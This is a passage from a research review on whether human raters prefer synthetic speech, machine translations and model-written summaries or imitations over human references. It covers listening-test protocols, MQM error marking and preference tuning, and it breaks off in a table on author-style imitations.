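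The labelled reference may also help listeners hear real differences. The recording kept the highest average in every variant, including the two without a label. In Hindi, the anchor was the recording with its higher frequencies removed, which sounded worse than the original but kept the human reader's timing and intonation. It outscored all three systems even without a labelled reference, at 71.83 against 68.75 for the best of them. Some of the faults on the scoresheets would also be errors in any reading of the sentence, such as the words FastSpeech2 skipped in Hindi.

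Both explanations seem partly right. The label exaggerates the recording's lead, but removing the label does not reproduce the Tamil blind comparison, in which StyleTTS2 scored higher than the recording. The remaining disagreement could come from the different scales, from hearing five clips instead of two, or from the small number of CMOS listeners. The English results have the same pattern. StyleTTS2 had a CMOS of +0.21 ± 0.12 against the recording but trailed it by 9 points in standard MUSHRA. With the scoresheet and no label, the gap was 1.1 points, well within the margin of error.

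The 90-point rule mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers applied stricter versions of it to the Hindi ratings, the recording's score rose and the systems' scores fell, but the systems' ranking stayed the same. A developer who only wants to choose between systems could therefore keep the rule. It is a bigger problem for judging whether a system has matched human speech, because that depends on how the system scores relative to the recording.

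### Claims that synthetic speech has caught up

A CMOS above zero can mean different things depending on the question listeners are asked. *EmphTTS* (2026) asks which clip is "more human-like". *TTSDS2* (2025) asks which is more natural, and its instructions say that this includes whether the speech seems to come from a real speaker. Neither asks which clip the listener likes better. If synthetic speech beats a recording on these questions, listeners found it more human-like or natural than a real person's speech, which suggests that the recording was dull or poor.

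*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested claims that synthetic speech matches human recordings by playing one clip at a time and asking listeners whether a person or a machine had produced it. StyleTTS2's developers had reported a CMOS of +0.28 on LJSpeech, a standard set of recordings. In the new test, listeners judged StyleTTS2 to be human 61% of the time on that set, compared with 78% for the real recordings. F5-TTS, with a reported CMOS of +0.31 on another set, was judged human 47% of the time across three sets, compared with 74% for recordings. People can evidently prefer a clip in a comparison even though they would recognise it as synthetic. Listeners were told to attend to robotic sound, odd pauses and other giveaways, so they probably identified synthetic speech more often than they would in ordinary listening.

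Two commercial systems did much better on expressive conversational speech by professional voice actors. PlayHT passed as human 71.5% of the time and ElevenLabs 69.9%, compared with 70.7% for the actors. In a MUSHRA test on the same material, PlayHT scored 85.4 and ElevenLabs 80.4, both above the actors' 74.8. These are the strongest results here for a preference over recordings. The open-source system XTTS also scored above the actors, at 76.6, but passed as human only 41.8% of the time. Listeners in the MUSHRA test must often have given high scores to XTTS speech that other people could tell was artificial.

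Strictly applying the 90-point rule would have removed some of these listeners. A listener who gives the hidden recording at least 90 in at least 85% of items must give it an average of at least 0.85 × 90 = 76.5. The actors' average was lower.

In other studies, listeners still rated recordings higher. In *CtrlSpeech* (2026), the best model had a CMOS of −0.16 on one test set and −0.23 on another. For *MultiVox* (2025), ten experts rated the naturalness of questions in which cues such as emotion mattered as well as the words. They gave 4.5 out of 5 to professional actors, 3.3 to ElevenLabs and 2.1 to the open-source CosyVoice. ElevenLabs matched actors in another study, but the material and the test were different, and the studies may have used different versions of the system.

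The cleanest evidence on how the question asked affects listeners' choices comes from *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026). Actors improvised calls as customer-service agents, and six commercial systems spoke the same words. There were 199 listeners in two groups. In each trial, a listener heard the caller, then the actor's reply and one system's version of it in either order, all with telephone sound quality. One group said which agent sounded more like a real person, and the other said which they would prefer to talk to.

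On average, listeners chose the system over the actor in 19% of trials when judging human-likeness and 36% when judging preference. Both groups heard the same trials, so the 17-point difference comes from the question each group was asked, apart from chance differences between the groups. Cartesia, the most popular system, reached 49% on preference (95% range 42% to 57%) but still clearly lost on human-likeness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that reproduced the average rates would score the systems 1.45 below the actors on human-likeness and 0.58 below them on preference.

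In a second experiment, Girard and colleagues compared the six systems with one another, which gives a hint about what listeners liked. Listeners favoured faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses on both questions. More variation in pitch made a voice more attractive to talk to but not more human-like. An animated voice may suit a service call better than a realistic bored one, and it doesn't contradict the text. The preference is a problem only if the developer wants to imitate a particular speaker faithfully.

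The study also found that automatic scores were a poor substitute for listeners. UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA are neural networks trained on people's ratings to predict how natural a speech clip sounds. All three rated the real actors below every system, although listeners found the actors the most human. None of the scores reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to.

### Restored speech with the wrong words

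When noise hides part of a word, a restoration program can leave that part unclear or invent a plausible sound to replace it. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucinations, which change the content, from acoustic hallucinations, which change the speaker's voice. Either kind can occur without making the output sound bad.

*Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between programs that repair speech recordings damaged by noise, echoes, lost data and other faults. An automatic speech recogniser transcribed the outputs to measure how many characters were right, and another program compared the speaker's voice with the original.

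| Version | Listener score, English | Character accuracy, English | Speaker similarity, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged recording | 2.13 | 70.3% | 0.55 |
| T1, overall winner | 3.24 | 79.2% | 0.76 |
| T13, purely generative | 3.69 | 68.0% | 0.47 |

Listeners gave T13 the highest score of any entry, although its speech was less accurate than the damaged recordings and its voices were less similar to the original speakers. Its character accuracy across all six languages was 67.9%, against 73.4% for the damaged recordings. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Japanese, which the official training data did not include, and its Japanese output sometimes resembled English or another European language when the noise was heavy.

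Listeners heard each clip alone, with no original to compare it to, and answered "How do you rate the overall quality of the following speech sample?" The question did not mention the words or the speaker, which helps explain the scores. Saijo and colleagues conclude that generative restoration needs a listening test that takes the words and the speaker into account.

*P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis, adds listener scores for German, Chinese and Japanese. It also measures how closely the sequence of speech sounds in each output matches a clean recording, where 1 is a perfect match. For Chinese, T13 scored 0.56, below the damaged recordings at 0.59 and far below T1 at 0.78. Yet listeners rated T13 higher than T1, at 3.33 versus 3.16. The researchers describe the problem as output that sounds like the language being tested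 but is not actually that language.

Some of these listeners may not have known the language well. The organisers checked fluency only by asking workers whether they were fluent. In the first round, the organisers' reliability checks accepted 82% of the English tests, but only 41% of the Chinese and 29% of the Japanese. Sach and colleagues strongly recommend using native listeners and reporting an automatic check of the speech sounds alongside every listener score.

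System-wide averages also can't show that listeners liked the clips with wrong words. Saijo and colleagues found that T13 occasionally invented content, particularly in heavy noise, and Sach and colleagues report a high degree of hallucination from an informal check of its German and English outputs. Neither group reports how listeners rated the affected clips, so listeners may have marked those down and scored the rest highly. A direct test would need pairs in which one output is faithful and the other changes a word. The results do show that ranking these systems by pleasantness would put the least faithful one first. In 2025 the organisers avoided this by combining 14 measures, which left T13 in 13th place. According to *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026), MOS and CMOS tests determine the final ranking in the next edition, so the questions put to listeners matter much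 more.

*AuraSE* (2026) reports a human score in which listeners judge the program's output against the damaged recording it was given. This should help them catch an output that contradicts what they can still hear in the recording, but it can't help much with words that the noise has hidden completely. The program also uses a transcript, along with the damaged recording, as evidence of the words.

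### Tuning without rewarding invented speech

In *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used automatic measures instead of human choices to label preferences. They generated several restorations of each damaged clip and compared them in pairs. One output won only if it scored higher on all four measures, which were perceived quality, signal quality, content preservation and similarity to the speaker's voice. An output that sounded better but changed more of the content therefore could not win. This produced about 80,000 pairs.

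The researchers trained three kinds of restoration model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the generator without a separate reward model. For a winner W and a loser L, the penalty is

−ln σ(β[ln(p(W)/p₀(W)) − ln(p(L)/p₀(L))]), where σ(x) = 1/(1+exp(−x)).

Here p is the probability that the model now assigns to an output, p₀ is the probability before tuning, and β is a positive constant. The penalty falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser.

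For one model, tuning on all four measures raised perceived quality from 4.56 to 4.85, the content score from 0.788 to 0.803 and voice similarity from 0.894 to 0.904. Tuning on perceived quality alone raised quality almost as much, to 4.81, but the content score slipped to 0.785, a drop too small to show that tuning for quality ruins the words. The stricter labels improved content without lowering quality, at least on the measures that the researchers had also used to choose the winners.

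When Zhang and colleagues made the true recording the winner in every pair, the model collapsed. The penalty depends only on the difference between winner and loser, so the model could reduce it by making everything except the recording extremely unlikely, without getting better at restoring speech. Pairs of the model's own outputs gave it smaller differences to learn from.

The safeguard compares outputs only with each other. An output with two wrong words can therefore be preferred to one with three, and the model is then trained towards an output that is still wrong. Perceived quality was measured with NISQA, one of the measures that scored real actors below synthetic voices in the customer-service study, so the protection against false speech comes mainly from the content and voice measures. On a test set of singing, voice similarity fell slightly for all three models after tuning, with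 the largest drop from 0.915 to 0.909.

Human listeners preferred the tuned versions to the untuned ones for all three models, by 45.5% to 9.1%, 54.5% to 24.2% and 36.4% to 21.2%, with the remaining comparisons tied. All these percentages are multiples of 1/33, so each test may have had as few as 33 judgments. With that few, the third result would be 12 choices against 7, which could easily be chance.

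## Do raters prefer machine translations to more accurate human ones?

A machine translation can differ from a human one in every sentence without containing an error. Preference labels are wrong if raters prefer a machine translation that changes the meaning of the source more than the human one does.

Most of the evidence comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which holds a yearly competition between translation programs. The organisers ask people to score the outputs, and often include a human translation as another competitor. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new scores for news translations from the 2020 competition. They covered 1,418 passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, with ten versions of each passage. Three of the German versions and two of the English versions were human.

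### Four scorings of the same translations

The competition's own raters scored each passage from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators rated the German versions by comparing them with the English source. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, rated the English versions by comparing them with another human translation instead of the Chinese source.

Freitag and colleagues gave the translations to three new groups, all of whom saw the source text. Crowd workers scored each passage from 0 to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale. Another six professionals marked every error they found, using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme.

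An MQM rater highlights the faulty words, names the type of error and rates its severity. Each error adds points, so a lower score is better. A major error, such as a wrong meaning, adds 5 points. Most minor errors add 1, but minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25. Suppose a translation drops the word "not", contains a clumsy phrase and has a harmless misplaced comma. One rater marks all three errors, for 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. A second misses the comma and gives 6, and a third marks only the missing "not" and gives 5. The passage's score is the average, 5.7.

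| Translation | Competition | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | no score | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 9th | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Best machine (VolcTrans) | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1st | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
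| Human A | 4th | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| Human paraphrase | 10th | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Best machine (Tohoku) | 3rd | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In the competition, Human B in English had come last of the nine scored versions, behind eight machine translations that all had more error points. The German paraphrase had also come last. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, with synonyms and new sentence structures.

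The result does not depend on the heavy weight given to major errors. In Chinese to English, Human B had slightly more minor errors than VolcTrans but far fewer major ones. If a major error counted for 1 point instead of 5, Human B would still have the lower error score, at roughly 1.4 points compared with 1.6 for VolcTrans.

### What changed the ranking

The two groups that used the 0–6 scale differed mainly in expertise. The crowd scored Human B in English 0.01 points below VolcTrans, while the professionals scored it 0.26 above. The crowd scored the German paraphrase 0.07 points below the best machine translation, and the professionals scored it 0.37 above. The professionals' averages are steadier because they gave three scores per passage to the crowd's one, but this alone would not favour the human versions.

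The crowd's ranks make its preferences look stronger than they were. It scored all ten English versions between 4.83 and 5.11, so Human B's 7th place mostly shows that the crowd could hardly tell the versions apart. If such raters had to choose between Human B and a machine, we would expect about half the labels to favour the version with more errors. That is a less serious fault than a real preference for the machine, but it would still hide most of the difference that the professionals saw.

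Having raters mark errors changed the results much less than their expertise did. The top four places were the same for both professional groups in both language pairs. Freitag and colleagues write that the gap between humans and machines is even more visible with MQM, the error-marking method, but the gap did not grow consistently relative to the spread among the machines. Human B in English led the best machine by 1.9 times that spread on the 0–6 scale and by 1.7 times under MQM. Marking errors also shows what is wrong with a translation and makes raters justify a low score.

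The effect of the scale is impossible to isolate because the raters also changed between the competition and the new crowd scores. For Chinese to English, the text they compared the output with changed too. The competition also scored different documents for different systems, and for German it had fewer than one usable score for every two passages, so some of the odd ranks may be noise. Lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the raters who put the German paraphrase last included translators.

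Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A rater who can match each German word to an English one quickly sees that nothing is missing, but has to think harder about a sentence with a new structure. The paraphrase's ranks fit this explanation, although a single paraphrase can't prove it. Raters who reward literal wording here penalise the human translation for rewording the source, which the task permits, and may overlook the machine's error in meaning.

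This preference is almost the opposite of the one for stronger colours in photographs. Nothing here suggests that raters liked embellished translations. Human translators were more likely than machines to add material that the source did not support, so a preference for embellishment should have favoured the human versions. The human English versions lost 0.11 points per passage for additions, compared with 0.025 for the machine versions. The machines lost most of their points for mistranslation, at 3.22 per passage compared with 1.69 for the humans.

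Automatic judges may also favour literal wording. FACET, a program that uses a language model to find errors without a reference translation, scored this year's WMT entries. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), human translations made by correcting a machine's output had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may be better, or FACET may penalise the freer wording of people who translate from scratch. The paper leaves the question open until human scores are available.

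### Earlier claims that machines had caught up

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its program had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters' scores for its translations did not differ significantly from their scores for a professional's. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences in random order. Half of the Chinese sentences had themselves been translated from English.

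Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank the same translations. They converted the rankings to TrueSkill scores, where a higher score means more wins. For texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's machine translation scored 1.20. For texts originally written in English, the machine scored slightly higher, 1.06 to 0.77, though the difference could be due to chance. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, which probably made the second group easier for the machine to translate.

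On the original Chinese texts, the professionals put the human version ahead by 1.05, and the researchers by only 0.38. Less expertise therefore shrank the human version's lead but did not reverse it, though the size of this effect is uncertain because there were only five raters. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) tested how much context matters. Professional translators saw the Chinese source with the human and machine versions and judged which better preserved the meaning. For single sentences, they chose the machine version 49.5% of the time and the human version 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. For whole articles, they chose the machine version 37.0% of the time and the human version 52.0%.

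Experts can also miss errors if the protocol shows them sentences without context. In one article, the machine translated a festival's name as "Ullambana" in the first sentence and "Python" in the next. A reader of the whole article sees that one of the names must be wrong, but a rater who sees only the second sentence may accept "Python Cultural Festival". A colleague who knew both languages checked the machine and human translations of 150 sentences in context, without knowing which were which, and found errors in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones.

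Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily to make the English fluent. The editing seems to have removed content. Words that mattered to the meaning were missing from 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine translation. Translators who read whole articles alongside the source preferred the first human translation to the second on meaning, by 64% to 27%. Raters who judged only fluency, without seeing the source, preferred the second by 44% to 34%, though that difference could be due to chance.

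These two results resemble the mixed pairs described earlier, since the edited version leaves out more of the source. Raters judging meaning would clearly penalise the omissions, while raters judging fluency would not. The question raters were asked and the material they could see changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Some human translations in the Microsoft test were poor. An English headline about a loft getting a cozy makeover had been translated into Chinese and back. The human version read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which doesn't mention a loft. Both professional translators correctly preferred the machine version, which did.

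In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) checked three further claims, all from the 2019 competition. For English to German, neither translators nor other bilingual raters showed a significant preference, so the machine output matched that human translation. For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human version.

Raters disagreed most on German-to-English translation. One rater, who knew German well but was not a translator, preferred the machine translation to the better of two human translations by 66% to 19%. Two professional translators preferred the human version, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%. With ties left out, the Bradley–Terry formula would score the machine translation 1.27 above the human one based on the first rater's choices, and 0.40 below it based on the translators'. A reward model would therefore learn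 opposite preferences from the two sets of choices, but this reversal depends on one untrained rater, and the untrained raters in the other two language pairs showed no similar pattern.

A poor reference could have produced the apparent tie in the competition's ratings. The raters had judged both the machine translation and the better human translation against the other human translation, which Toral's two professionals liked less. The machine's wording was much closer to that reference than the better human translation's was, so raters may have penalised the better translation for being different.

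### When the machine is more accurate

Machine translation has improved since then, so an expert's preference for it can no longer count as a mistake by default. WMT has professionals mark errors in both the human reference and the machine outputs. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, used these marks to rank the reference against the machine outputs. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

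| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of human reference | Its error points | Best machine's error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

Across the three years, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. In 2024 the range was 19% to 48%. The highest figures are partly due to strict raters, who also marked unusually many errors in the machine outputs. Because the raters and texts changed from year to year, we cannot tell from the scores how much of the reversal comes from better machines and how much from weaker references.

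In the Spanish test, the human reference translation had over four times as many error points as the best machine translation. An expert who prefers the machine translation because it has fewer errors has labeled it correctly. In 2020, however, professionals who checked the source found fewer errors in the human translations that the competition had ranked last than in the machine ones.

Expert error marks are imperfect too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own marks. They deleted about a tenth and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. A lead as small as the 0.13 points in Japanese to Chinese is therefore uncertain, especially since only one person marked each passage. Marking mistakes are less likely to explain the Spanish lead, because raters would have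 had to miss several times as many errors as they found in the machine translation, while missing few in the reference.

Kim and colleagues also ran a small test that isolates the effect of errors better than the comparisons between human and machine translations do. They took human-corrected translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean and damaged copies of them in seven ways, such as reversing a negation, swapping a name or adding an unsupported sentence. Two native speakers per language saw the source with both versions of 300 passages and said which they preferred. They chose the undamaged version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. Many of the errors were blatant, so the test is weak evidence about subtle ones. But people who can see the source and notice an error evidently do not like it, so the crowd's scores in 2021 are better explained by raters missing errors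 than by raters liking them.

This year's competition has ten language pairs with no human reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how substitutes were made. Seven language models translated the documents, automatic quality measures selected one version of each, and another model corrected it where necessary. Human raters later found that some of these references matched the strongest competitors, while others scored up to 17 points lower. A machine-made reference can be as misleading as a bad human one, and raters still need the source text to tell whether it is.

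### Readers of translated novels

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by two AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The systems translated, reviewed and revised the text in several rounds. Fifteen avid readers each read both versions of two excerpts of about 8,000 words, and a day later they compared the same excerpts in short sections. They never saw the originals, so their choices concern the English prose and can't show which version was more accurate.

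After reading whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they judged section by section, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), and this result remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences between readers and books. Readers also highlighted more than twice as many words as poor in the machine translations. But the preference varied greatly between books, and for one novel readers chose the machine translation in 88% of the sections.

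Literal wording did not help the machine with these readers. Its translation of one Polish novel included the words "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". One reader understood the sentence but found the human translator's version, with legs that "won't do what they're told to", much easier and more natural. Crowd workers who score news translations against a source have a reason to like wording they can match phrase by phrase, whereas someone reading a novel without the source notices mainly how the English sounds.

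Three automatic measures, one of them a language model acting as judge, all favoured the machine versions. Freitag and colleagues had found that automatic measures ranked the machine systems in their German test fairly well, but did much worse once the human translations were included. The average rank correlation with the MQM scores fell from 0.64 to 0.12. A developer who replaced human labels with such measures could therefore favour machine-like prose that readers like less.

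After reading both versions, readers correctly identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 cases, about as often as by guessing. In 28 of the 30 cases, they thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine translation. They may have favoured whichever version they thought was human, or they may have assumed that the better version must be human. The study can't separate these explanations because readers made this final guess after stating their preference. A test that labelled the versions "human" and "machine" at random could separate them.

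## Do readers prefer summaries and imitations that depart from the human text?

The target of a summary is its source. A good summary gives the main points of an article and adds nothing that the article doesn't support. The reference summary is usually one person's work, and another writer could reasonably have chosen other points. When a model imitates a novelist, the target is the novelist's manner of writing, and the novelist's own text is the best evidence of it.

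### The same summaries under four protocols

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers judge the same summaries in four ways. The summaries came from 12 programs and covered 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

In the first protocol, workers saw only the summaries and had to imagine that each one summarised a longer news article, then rate how good it was from 1 to 5. In the second, they also saw the article and rated how well the summary captured its key points, considering whether it contained "all and only the important aspects". In the third, they saw the human reference instead of the article and rated how similar the information in the two summaries was.

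The fourth protocol replaced the overall rating with a checklist. The researchers split each reference into short facts, such as "Oscar is Brazilian", and workers marked which of them appeared in the summary. The score is the share of facts found, reduced if the summary is longer than the reference:

score = share × exp(min(0, (1 − s/r)/2)),

where s and r are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words. For example, a 70-word summary that contains half the facts in a 55-word reference scores 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.44.

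Liu and colleagues then averaged each program's scores under each protocol and correlated the averages.

| What is compared across the 12 programs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings without the article and with it | 0.926 |
| Ratings with the article and against the reference | −0.247 |
| Ratings with the article and the checklist | −0.093 |
| Ratings against the reference and the checklist | 0.762 |
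| Summary length and ratings without the article | 0.833 |
| Summary length and ratings with the article | 0.875 |
| Summary length and ratings against the reference | −0.550 |

Workers ranked the twelve programs almost identically with and without the article. Although twelve is a small number, the correlation is high enough to be fairly secure, with a 95% range of about 0.75 to 0.98. The correlation of −0.247 between ratings made with the article and ratings made against the reference has a range of about −0.72 to 0.38, so the two sets of ratings did not match, but there is no clear evidence that they ran in opposite directions.

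A closer analysis of four of the workers gave a similar result. A worker's ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.404 with their own ratings without it, but only 0.188 with other workers' ratings with the article. A worker's rating was therefore easier to predict from what they thought of the summary before reading the article than from what other readers of the article thought. Some of this could be because workers remembered summaries they had already scored.

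Liu and colleagues conclude that readers may rate summaries by a general preference that has little to do with the article. The high correlation supports this, but it does not show that the preference is misplaced. A clear summary that seems complete may actually be good, in which case it would deserve a high rating both times.

### How much of this is length?

All 12 programs wrote longer summaries than the human writers, whose references averaged 55 words. Workers with the article tended to rate programs higher if their summaries were longer, while workers with the reference tended to rate them lower. That alone could produce the negative correlation between the two sets of ratings. With length held constant, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.58. The true value could be close to zero because there are so few programs, but workers under the two protocols may well agree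 about quality and disagree mainly about how long a summary should be.

Length does not fully explain the general preference. With length held constant, ratings with and without the article still correlate at about 0.74.

Whether extra length is an error depends on the target. The instruction to include only the important aspects discourages padding, but it sets no word limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the article. Some readers want the extra coverage, while others want the shortest useful version. Liu and colleagues recommend judging length separately, and note that older summarisation competitions set a maximum length.

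In a second round, workers rated summaries by GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, and by three smaller models, along with the human references. This version of GPT-3 had already been trained on outputs that people rated highly.

| Summary | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Rating against the reference | Share of reference facts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
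| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | not rated | not rated | 54.9 |

Workers rated GPT-3's summaries 0.87 points above the human references when they had no article and 0.82 points above when they had one, so having the article barely changed the gap. They also rated GPT-3's summaries above BART's, although the two were equally long and BART's contained more of the reference facts, so workers must have liked something other than length or coverage of those facts.

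One article in the study reported a collision between the Chelsea footballer Oscar and Arsenal's goalkeeper. BRIO's summary included seven of the nine reference facts, while GPT-3's included three. GPT-3 left out Oscar's nationality, for example, but reported that television pundits thought Chelsea should have had a penalty. Workers who were given the article rated GPT-3's summary higher, by 4.00 to 3.33, while those who compared the summaries with the reference rated BRIO's higher, by 3.66 to 3.33. If the article did report the pundits' view, including it was permitted, and arguably better than including the player's nationality.

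None of the four protocols measured whether the summaries were true. The checklist covers only facts from the reference, so a false sentence doesn't lower the score unless it makes the summary longer than the reference. Workers who had the article rated the summaries on key points. A careful worker might mark down an invented claim, but the question did not mention accuracy. The study therefore shows a preference for summaries that differ from the human reference, but it does not show a preference for unfaithful ones.

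### Preference and accuracy in summaries tuned on human choices

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers used RLHF to tune a language model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each post's writer had added a short summary, which served as the reference. Raters judged the summaries' accuracy as well as their overall quality.

Raters preferred the largest tuned model's summaries to the writers' own about 70% of the time. The model had learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered this to about 65%. On the Bradley–Terry log-odds scale, the model's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for about a quarter of the lead.

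Raters also scored coverage, accuracy and coherence separately. The tuned models did better on all three than models trained only to imitate human summaries, with the largest gain in coverage. Tuning on preferences therefore made the summaries more popular without lowering their average accuracy, at least with the amount of tuning the researchers chose. But the averages don't show which summary raters preferred when only the more complete summary in a pair contained an error.

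When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the largest reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But the reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than the people it was meant to imitate. The researchers had people make small edits to improve summaries. When those edits also made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

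All the tuned model's human feedback came from Reddit, but raters also scored its news summaries above the human references after an adjustment for length, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. These references came from the same CNN and Daily Mail collection that Liu and colleagues later used. They are easy to beat, since the OpenAI researchers found that raters preferred even the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

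They checked 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the three sentences. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. In those ten cases, the human reference departed from the source, and raters were right to prefer the three sentences. Faults like these probably also explain part of the low score that Liu and colleagues' workers gave human references.

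### Answers that seem less human but win more votes

When the task is to write like a person, a rater can judge the departure directly by saying which text in a pair looks more human. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked for both this judgment and a preference about the same pairs.

The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels. They asked language models to write an answer for each level, from one that users would ignore to one that would go viral. In the human test, 100 university students and graduates saw a real answer and a model's answer side by side, in random order and without the vote counts. The participants said which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which they would rather like or endorse.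 The researchers counted the majority choice for each pair.

| Model's answer | Pairs | More human-looking than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Rewritten to explain less | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The model's direct answers looked less human than the real ones in 93.3% of pairs, yet people preferred them in 60.4%, with a 95% range of 52% to 68%. The majority vote on which answer looked more human and the majority vote on preference chose different answers in 56.7% of pairs. These figures imply that the model's answer looked less human but was still preferred in 74 of the 134 pairs, or 55%. It looked more human but lost to the real answer in only two pairs.

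Both questions were on the same page, and Zhang and colleagues warn that one may have influenced the other. Someone who has just identified an answer as artificial might mark it down, or might deliberately disregard that judgment when rating it. We don't know which way any such effect would run. The customer-service study of synthetic speech put the two questions to separate groups and found a gap in the same direction as Zhang and colleagues did.

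The benchmark's real answers also came from every level, including ones that got very few votes. The models were told to write an answer for the same level, but a model's attempt at an unpopular answer may still be tidy and complete. If readers prefer it to an answer that the site's users ignored, that is not much evidence that people prefer artificial writing to good human writing.

Voters on the sites seem to prefer different qualities from those the models add when asked for a more popular answer. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, those with more explicit reasoning got slightly fewer votes, while those with vivid or memorable wording got more. Votes also depend on who writes an answer and when, so they don't isolate the effect of the wording.

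Zhang and colleagues used a language model to find passages that explained too much and rewrite them more naturally. The rewritten answers looked human more often, and preference for them rose from 60.4% to 67.4%, though that rise could be chance. This makes it harder to argue that readers like the artificial manner itself, since removing some of it should then have made the answers less popular.

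The original style was an error if the developer wanted the program to pass as an ordinary user. But for someone who wants a useful answer, an unusually orderly explanation is acceptable, and it matters more whether the explanation is true, which the students did not have to check.

### Imitations of famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested a task with a more exact target, the style of a particular author. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each imitation, the writers and three language models received the same 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and an outline of the passage's content.

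The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of imitations, one written by a human and one by an AI. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups saw the author's original passage when judging which imitation better captured the author's style, but not when judging which was better written. Nobody knew which imitation came from a model.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had a model describe the content of each, and trained the copy to produce the author's passage from the description. They left the originals that the human imitations were based on out of the training data.

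| AI imitation | Question | Share of MFA readers' choices for AI | Share of general readers' choices for AI |
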